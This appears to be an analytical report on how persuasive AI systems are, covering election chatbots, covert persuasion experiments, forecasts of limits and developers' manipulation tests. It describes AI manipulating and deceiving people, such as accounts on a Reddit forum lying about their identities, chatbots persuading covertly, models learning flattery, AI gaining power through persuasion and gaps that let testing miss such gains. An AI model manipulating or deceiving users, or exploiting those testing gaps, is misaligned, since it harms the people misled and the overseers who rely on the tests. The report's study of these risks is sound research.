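A few campaigns used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. One reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. An hour is much longer than the conversations in the experiments, which typically lasted 9 to 14 minutes. But even if every reply led to the five-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, texting 100,000 people would produce 1,700 conversations and change about 85 votes.

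Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was responding. The report dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

Tadepalli attributes the missing effects to experimental conditions that favour the persuader. Participants volunteer their attention, have time for long replies and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. Two months before the elections, Simon, an Oxford academic who studies AI's effects on society, had similarly argued that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. The basic-income experiment partly supports this. Openings were rare, as Simon would expect, but the covert arguments also had little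 effect on the people they reached, so showing someone a sentence is evidently not enough to hold their attention.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) rates AI's persuasive skill between that of an average person and that of an average professional. Linch trusts a general impression of real-world effects more than the experiments, but is moderately uncertain.

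Much of the apparent disagreement with Tadepalli, who calls the best models superhuman persuaders "on paper", comes from definitions. Linch counts building relationships, attracting attention and influencing whole populations as persuasive skills. Someone who can win any argument but can't get anyone to listen is an excellent persuader by the narrower definition and a poor one by Linch's. The choice of definition also affects what to expect next. If getting attention is a skill, AI systems may improve at it too, whereas Simon treats it as an obstacle that better arguments cannot remove.

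### Influence that nobody notices

A successful covert campaign might leave no obvious trace, so the failures that observers find may give a misleading picture. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98 percent of human users. Paid raters in an earlier OpenAI test had placed GPT-4o's written arguments only around the 78th percentile.

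The accounts also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and a third a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch considers the deception unethical but thinks it made the experiment more realistic, since people who misuse AI persuasion will lie too. The experiment is a rare case of AI deceiving members of the public who didn't know they were being studied. But people visit that forum to have their views challenged, so the model didn't have to win their attention, which is the main difficulty elsewhere. The researchers also compared the AI accounts with users who had chosen their own discussions, not with a randomly assigned control group.

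Hidden influence is most plausible when it is small, because a campaign that shifted a national vote by half a point might never be discovered, while a 10-point shift would be hard to miss. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could detect covert persuasion by a company's chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political, since the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. This should work if the chatbot tries to persuade everyone, but it would work less well if the chatbot misleads only certain users, unless the auditors could convincingly pose as them.

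### Slow adoption and chatbots that speak first

The effects may also be missing because few people have yet used AI in the way the experiments tested. Most of the reported spending in 2026 went to advertisements, and only a few campaigns tried chatbots. People also seldom bring up politics themselves. Only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, even though the midterms were weeks away. Both could change as people rely on chatbots for more of their decisions. This explanation will become less plausible if persuasive chatbots become common in later campaigns and the effects still don't appear in the results.

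AI systems that start conversations themselves would be a bigger change. Most chatbots wait for the user to choose a subject, which is why the covert chatbot had so few chances to argue. Velez and colleagues added the news story and suggested topics, and they estimate that reaching as many people without them would have taken another 11 weeks. An assistant that picks its user's news every morning, or sends messages unprompted, could create those chances all the time.

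AI persuasion could also reach people indirectly, even if they never chat with an AI. In a discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, one participant pointed out that an AI system could target a politician's allies, constituents and social media as well as the politician, who might have no way to avoid it.

A persuader that speaks first risks being ignored or noticed. Nearly everyone ignored the campaign's text messages, and Grok's remarks about South Africa were impossible to overlook. Velez and colleagues also took the opening messages from real covert conversations and generated new replies under instructions to persuade openly. A model that predicts which replies users will prefer scored the open replies lower than the covert ones. A company that pushes harder therefore risks losing customers. This matters less when people cannot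 easily switch, such as when their employer requires them to use a particular assistant.

Fraud depends much less than election campaigning on holding a large audience. A fraudster who texts a million people and gets the same 1.7 percent response rate as the campaign will have 17,000 conversations, and may need only a few to succeed. The low response rates that limit AI persuasion in elections therefore offer little protection against fraud, and each improvement in the chatbot's skill would raise the number of victims among those who reply.

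## Whether persuasiveness measured today limits what comes later

Every gain in persuasive skill would help fraudsters, so it matters how much more persuasive AI systems can become. In the 2026 contests with debaters and canvassers, AI systems moved political opinions by about 14 points in roughly 15 minutes. Some people think figures like this are close to the most that later models will achieve. Others think today's models may already be more persuasive than these figures show, or that the figures overstate what happens in practice.

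There is good evidence for an upper limit on AI persuasiveness only for short written messages. Experiments may both underestimate how much a model can persuade an attentive listener and overestimate how much it persuades people in ordinary use, because few people outside experiments listen for long.

### The 2024 forecast of a ceiling

The highest persuasiveness measured so far doesn't show how persuasive models could become, just as the fastest mile run in one town doesn't show how fast people can run. To establish that persuasion has a ceiling, researchers would need to find that models stop becoming more persuasive while they continue to improve in other ways.

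Short messages come closest to showing that persuasiveness measured today limits what comes later. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) predicted an "imminent ceiling" of about 12 points on how far larger models could move readers with one message. In their later British experiments, messages by GPT-4.5 moved readers only 0.8 points further than messages by GPT-4o, which fits the forecast.

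Conversations have since produced larger effects. The AI systems in the 2026 contests averaged 13.9 points, and the most persuasive combination in the *Science* study reached 15.9. But these results do not refute the forecast, which was about 200-word messages. The studies also differed in country, issues and control group, and any of these could account for a gap of 2 to 4 points. A comparison within the *Science* study is more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a message or a conversation with the same model, and conversation added about 3 points. A limit on how persuasive a model's 200-word messages can be therefore does not apply to its ten-minute conversations.

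The 2024 experiment also included no models trained to persuade, so models with that training may exceed the limit on persuasiveness that it suggests for larger models.

### How far more facts could go

In the contests, slowing an AI system down cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its effect by 4.2 points. If each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, one can estimate how many claims a further gain would take:

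claims needed = 37 × (37 / 12)^(extra points / 4.2)

| Extra points | Claims in one conversation | Words, at the same length per claim | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 1,900 | 8 minutes |
| 4.2 | 114 | 5,900 | 24 minutes |
| 8.4 | 352 | 18,000 | 75 minutes |

Another gain of about 4 points would take 114 claims. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed for an adult, just reading them would take longer than the whole median conversation.

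The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If every claim added the same amount, the next 4.2 points would take only 25 more claims, or 62 in all. Hackenburg and colleagues fit a straight line in the *Science* study, but their models rarely made more than about 25 claims, so the line is weak evidence about what happens at 60. The estimate could also be too low. The researchers had reduced the AI's speed, length and number of claims together, and if the claims accounted for only half of the lost 4.2 points, gaining another 4.2 would take 352 claims in all.

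All this limits only one way of becoming more persuasive, supplying more facts in one sitting. A persuader can also choose better facts. The coached debaters tied with the slowed AI although it made far more claims, so choosing their claims well may have gained them about 3.6 points. An AI system that learned to do the same while still making 37 claims per conversation might gain as much. It could also spread its facts over several days. Three ordinary conversations would contain 111 claims, though their effects might not add up.

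### Whether people can be persuaded only so far

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, counts choosing which true facts to gather as a persuasive skill. Economists have worked out how much this skill can achieve against a perfectly rational listener. In a standard example, a judge thinks a defendant has a 30 percent chance of being guilty and will convict if that rises to 50 percent. The prosecutor must report the results honestly but chooses how to investigate.

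The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. It will point to guilt in 60 percent of cases:

0.30 + 0.70 × 3/7 = 0.60

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that only 30 percent are guilty. Half of the convicted defendants are guilty, and a 50 percent chance of guilt is just enough for a conviction.

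No prosecutor can win more than 60 percent of cases against this judge, because her beliefs after hearing the evidence must average out to the 30 percent she started with. The limit is the starting belief divided by the belief needed for action, here 0.30 / 0.50. If she required 90 percent certainty, the prosecutor could win at most a third of cases. Demanding strong evidence before a serious decision therefore protects people even from a persuader of unlimited skill, as long as they know how that persuader chose the evidence. Real listeners seldom know this, so the limit does not hold for them.

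Sceptics of superhuman persuasion make a different argument, that some activities reward skill much more than others. Any careful player can force a draw in tic-tac-toe, but a few people are far better than everyone else at chess and mathematics, where the rules are fixed and luck matters little. Persuasion may be closer to tic-tac-toe, because people are unpredictable and resist when they notice pressure. Famous politicians rarely rise to power more than once, or in more than one kind of political system, so much of their success may have been due to timing. Hypnotists need willing subjects, and salespeople succeed largely by finding the right customers and approaching many of them.

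The contests give some support to the argument that persuasiveness has a natural limit. The best individual debater moved people by 9.9 points, only about twice as much as a random member of the public, whereas a chess champion would beat a random opponent practically every time. But the AI systems exceeded the human range mainly by writing more, so the narrow gap between people may have had as much to do with typing speed as with any natural limit. AI systems can also cheaply find the right customers and ask many of them. If individual skill counts for little, the danger depends more on people's exposure to these systems.

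Training a model to persuade is also harder than training it to do mathematics, because no computer can check whether an argument changed someone's mind. The reward model in the *Science* study learned from 56,283 real conversations and still added only 0.6 points to the persuasiveness of the companies' own models. A large company could still afford such data. At the $2.39 per person that Chen and colleagues estimated for recruiting on Prolific, 56,283 new conversations would cost about $135,000. A shop could get similar feedback free by recording which of its chatbot's conversations ended in a sale.

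People's limited attention is a stronger reason to expect small effects, as the experiment on covert persuasion suggests. But it limits how many people a persuader reaches and for how long, so it is not evidence of how persuasive a later model would be to someone who relies on it every day.

### What short conversations leave out

A measured result sets a lower limit on AI persuasiveness only under the conditions tested, which were mostly short text chats between strangers. Better instructions and extra training both raised models' scores, so today's models can be more persuasive under those conditions than their average scores suggest. Other conditions could make them more or less persuasive. For example, a voice could add warmth or urgency, but speaking would slow the AI down.

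Long relationships may matter more. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who had heard the case against it. They also reported more trust in AI. Misleading people therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the trust built over a long relationship, at least while they don't know they were misled.

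An assistant that acts for its user can also affect outcomes without changing the user's opinion. If it searches for flights and shows the user three, it has already ruled out the rest. Asking users to rate their opinions from 0 to 100 would not detect this influence.

### Persuading people by offering them good deals

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence. If AI systems became far better than people at finding such actions, they could be superhumanly persuasive without deceiving anyone. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI system could be, and expects that bound to be high.

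One person can offer another only a limited amount, so Binder compares the most powerful persuaders to market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell shares and keep a small margin. They profit by enabling trades that buyers and sellers would have struggled to arrange themselves. A persuader who knows what many people want can benefit in the same way by arranging exchanges of favours.

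Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became leader of the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The post carried almost no formal authority, and its two previous holders had lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable. If one senator wants a second senator's seat, the second wants a third's, and the third wants the first's, no two of them can make a deal, but someone who knows what all three want can arrange a trade that satisfies everyone. Johnson made many such arrangements, trading votes, campaign money and help with local projects as well as seats. He became very powerful although many senators disliked and distrusted him.

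An AI system could find deals between people on a much larger scale. Ten people form 45 possible pairs of trading partners, and 1,000 people form almost half a million. Each successful deal would also give people a reason to tell the system more about what they want, which would help it find the next one.

Every deal could leave both sides better off and still add to a concentration of power that nobody wanted. Someone who refuses gives up the whole benefit of the deal and hardly slows the system down, because everyone else can still accept. Binder thinks competing AI systems might keep each other's share of the gains small, but warns that the best one could use its early profits to pull further ahead.

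The argument shows that chat experiments miss an important source of influence, since the AI systems in them had nothing to trade. It is less convincing as evidence for a lower bound on persuasive skill. Johnson held a central position in the Senate, so senators had to deal with him. An AI system would have to be given, or acquire, a similar position, with access to private information and the means to deliver what it promised.

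### Combining the skills of the best human persuaders

Some people think superhuman persuasion must be possible because a few humans are already remarkably good at it. A salesperson, preacher or politician may fail with most listeners but easily persuade a certain type of person. An AI system that had mastered all their styles could use whichever one suited the person it was talking to.

How much combining persuasive styles would help depends on whether they work on different people. Suppose there are ten styles, each of which works on 10 percent of the population. If they all work on the same people, combining them adds nothing. If a person's responses to the different styles are independent, about 65 percent of people respond to at least one (1 − 0.9^10). If each style works on a different tenth of the population, together they work on everyone.

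Experiments so far suggest that combining styles adds little in politics. In the *Science* study, giving models personal information about the listener increased persuasion by less than half a point. Models free to choose among several strategies were less persuasive than models told to present facts, but they may have been bad at choosing. The conversations were also about public policy, and people may differ more in what would get them to join a movement or trust a stranger with their savings.

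### Levels of persuasive power

People who argue about superhuman persuasion often have very different abilities in mind. One ranking from online discussions of AI risk separates them, with the most modest ability first:

| Level | What the AI system could do | Reason to think it possible | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below human | Persuade less well than a friend or a decent salesperson | Chatbots already explain things convincingly | People know it is a machine and can close the laptop |
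| Ordinary human | Match a good car salesman, or a relative who really wants something | Most people spend little time learning to persuade | It has no money, status or friendship to offer in return |
| Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a cause | A few humans have done it, and people may defer to an AI that runs things well | Such leaders depended on their circumstances and on mass publicity |
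| Many leaders at once | Do the same to large numbers of people, with a message tailored to each | Religions and manifestos spread widely without tailoring | About 100 versions of a message might work as well as millions |
| Hypnotic | Make people do some things they would never normally do | People sometimes act out of character | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject, and may be mere playing along |
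| Complete control | Make a person perform any action | Some state of the brain precedes every action | Words and sounds may carry too little information to produce an exact state |

AI systems are more persuasive than an ordinary human in text conversations about politics or small donations. No one has come close to persuading people to devote their lives to a cause in a controlled experiment. Charismatic leaders have also depended heavily on their circumstances. Rasputin, for example, gained influence over the Russian royal family largely because the parents believed he could heal their son's haemophilia.

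The person who proposed the ranking would be surprised by anything ranked above "many leaders at once", which seems reasonable. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but only after making those cells sensitive to light and shining light on the brain. A seizure is also a general breakdown, which is far easier to cause than a specific action.

Doubts about mind control do little to rule out the lower levels, which could be dangerous enough.

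### Linch's case for superhuman influence

Linch defines superhuman persuasion as being clearly better than the best humans in several important respects. For example, an AI system would qualify if it were substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or than Zhou Enlai, China's first premier, at diplomacy. It would not need hypnosis or irresistible arguments.

Linch believes that AI systems today are well within the human range of persuasiveness and are reasonably likely to move significantly beyond it in the near future. Linch also believes that this ability would be important in many of the likeliest ways AI systems could seize power. Even without a takeover, very persuasive systems could spread false beliefs when people most need to understand AI, or lock in people's values before they have thought them through. Linch therefore wants much more work on countermeasures.

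A model would exert some of this influence without planning to. Linch includes cases where the training process, rather than the model, does the optimising, as when a model learns to flatter people because flattery gets good ratings. Tests for deliberate scheming alone would miss this tendency.

The argument depends most on the claim that AI will soon exceed the best humans at persuasion, which is also the hardest claim to test. Binder's argument and the argument from combining styles both suggest that this could happen, but they don't establish when. After recent reports that AI is speeding up AI research, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI systems can do all of that research themselves.

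### A crowd tries to persuade one man

In 2025, a newsletter writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, tried to find out what strong human persuasion looks like. He opened a market on whether Manifold users could persuade him to settle it as "yes", and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". At the start, he would have put his chance of holding out at about 80 percent.

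Users threatened him with bad ratings and offered him cat pictures, and one threatened to cut off their own toes. He eventually settled the market as "yes". About $4,000 in donations to charity helped persuade him, although he thought people might have given half of it anyway. A man who wrote to him every day and met him in person also helped persuade him, and this man turned out to have a side bet with his own son.

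He concluded that persuasion provokes resistance, because each time one side pushed harder, the other did too. He also concluded that persuasion is slow and complicated, so a test based on short texts will probably miss most of it, and that AI systems were not yet superhuman at it.

This is weak evidence about AI. All the persuaders were human, and the 2026 contests had not yet taken place. There was only one subject, who could decide for himself when to give in, and a reader objected that anyone with $4,000 could have bought the result. But the story involved weeks of contact, a meeting in person and something to offer, all of which the chat experiments lacked.

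His point about resistance applies best to public campaigns. If two equally skilled AI systems argue opposite sides to the same voters, their effects may largely cancel out. In a private conversation with a fraudster's chatbot, nobody is arguing the other side. Pressure from one person can also prompt others to add to it, as when one friend urges someone to have a drink and the rest of the group joins in.

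Part of the disagreement about superhuman persuasion is over whether bribery and blackmail count. If they do, an AI system with money and secrets could be very persuasive without being eloquent. Linch excludes crude bribes and threats, which seems sensible for judging what a chat experiment can reveal about skill, but anyone assessing the total danger would have to include them.

### Whether the figures overstate what happens in practice

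There is better evidence that experiments overstate today's practical effects. Most of the effect on opinions fades within months, and covert arguments in ordinary use hardly moved anyone. Changed beliefs don't always change behaviour either. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations. The case for a conspiracy theory had raised belief about as much as the case against it had lowered belief, but it had little effect on the posts, while the case against had a large positive effect.

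Linch adds that people in jobs that depend on persuasion seem to use language models about as much as other office workers do. If the models already matched professionals at many parts of those jobs, one would expect usage to be very high, as it is among software engineers. But this is an impression, not a measurement, and salespeople may use the models less because much of their work happens on the phone or in person.

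None of this limits how persuasive later models could become, but it is a reason not to use laboratory scores directly to forecast votes or money lost.

### How developers act on these measurements

AI developers have to decide how to handle persuasion before anyone knows how persuasive AI can become. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", a threshold above which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. As of July 2026, the newest version of its rules that it listed was version 3.1, from April 2026.

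A model reaches the threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, and severe additional harm could reasonably follow. The definition contains no number, and Google calls it exploratory. A lower alert level is meant to give warning before a model crosses the threshold between tests. Google recommends only moderate security against theft for a model that crosses the threshold, because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

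Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the threshold. Its researchers measured how often the model used manipulative cues and ran an experiment with 610 people to see how well it changed beliefs and behaviour. The model used these cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help someone decide. Google gave this increase little weight because the threshold concerns people misusing a model. It relied mainly on the effectiveness results, which showed no significant improvement, and concluded that the model had not come near the alert level.

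The experiment could have missed a considerable improvement. 421 people talked to a chatbot. If half of them talked to each model and about 40 percent acted as the chatbot intended, the two models would have had to differ by about 9 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. In the later, larger experiments, Gemini 3 Pro's whole advantage over information cards in getting people to sign a petition was 5 to 7 points. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two models would take about 1,500 people per model.

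Google has since expanded this work. Google DeepMind (2026) described measuring both effectiveness and propensity as the way to understand manipulation and design better safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion and kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement as the tracked categories. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Those steps can reduce harm, but they don't require anyone to test whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one.

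### Which test would catch a constant tendency

If a new model tries to manipulate people exactly as often as its predecessor but succeeds more often, a test of propensity would show no change. A test of efficacy could detect the difference, but only if the difference or the experiment is large enough.

| What changes in the new model | Test of efficacy | Test of propensity |
|---|---|---|
| It persuades better and manipulates as often | Can detect it | Finds no change |
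| It manipulates more often and persuades as well | Finds no change | Can detect it |
| It manipulates more often because manipulation now works | Can detect the added skill | Can detect it, if the test gives the model something to gain |
| More people use it | Finds no change | Finds no change |

A fixed threshold can also let harm grow while every model passes. Suppose a developer sets the alert level at a 10 percent success rate for manipulation, and a new model raises the rate from 2 percent to 8 percent. If the new model attempts manipulation as often as the old one, the harm is four times as great, but neither the test of success rate nor the test of frequency would stop its release. To notice the increase, the developer would have to multiply the success rate by the frequency of attempts and the number of people exposed.

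Small improvements can also go undetected if developers compare each model only with the previous one. Four successive gains of 3 points add up to 12, but an experiment that can detect only differences of 9 points or more would probably miss each of them. Including the same old model in every experiment would reveal the accumulated gain.

Under Google's rules, a model below every threshold counts as an acceptable risk. For models above a threshold, Google DeepMind lists the model's propensities as a factor in assessing the risk that it escapes human control, but not in assessing the risk of misuse, and it classifies manipulation as misuse. A model that manipulates slightly on its own initiative does not fit neatly into either category.

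Google fully tests each new leading model before its first release outside the company. It repeats the tests for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for safety. It makes this decision after each round of post-training, using such things as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. These measures could miss a gain specific to persuasion. For example, two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

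Experiments with thousands of people after every update would be slow and expensive. A developer could instead have a model count the factual claims in a standard set of conversations, and run the full experiment when the number rises. This would detect gains from the best-understood source of persuasive skill, but not gains from better timing or building trust. The developer would also need to run a new experiment after adding features such as voice, long-term memory or the ability to start conversations, even if the model stayed the same.

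Tests of propensity are cheaper because they can use simulated users, so developers can repeat them after every round of training and every change to a chatbot's standing instructions. A good result may not last, as Kowal and colleagues found with Gemini. Developers also need to repeat them whenever a model becomes more persuasive, even if nobody has tried to change its behaviour, since a model that was honest only because manipulation seldom worked may not stay honest.
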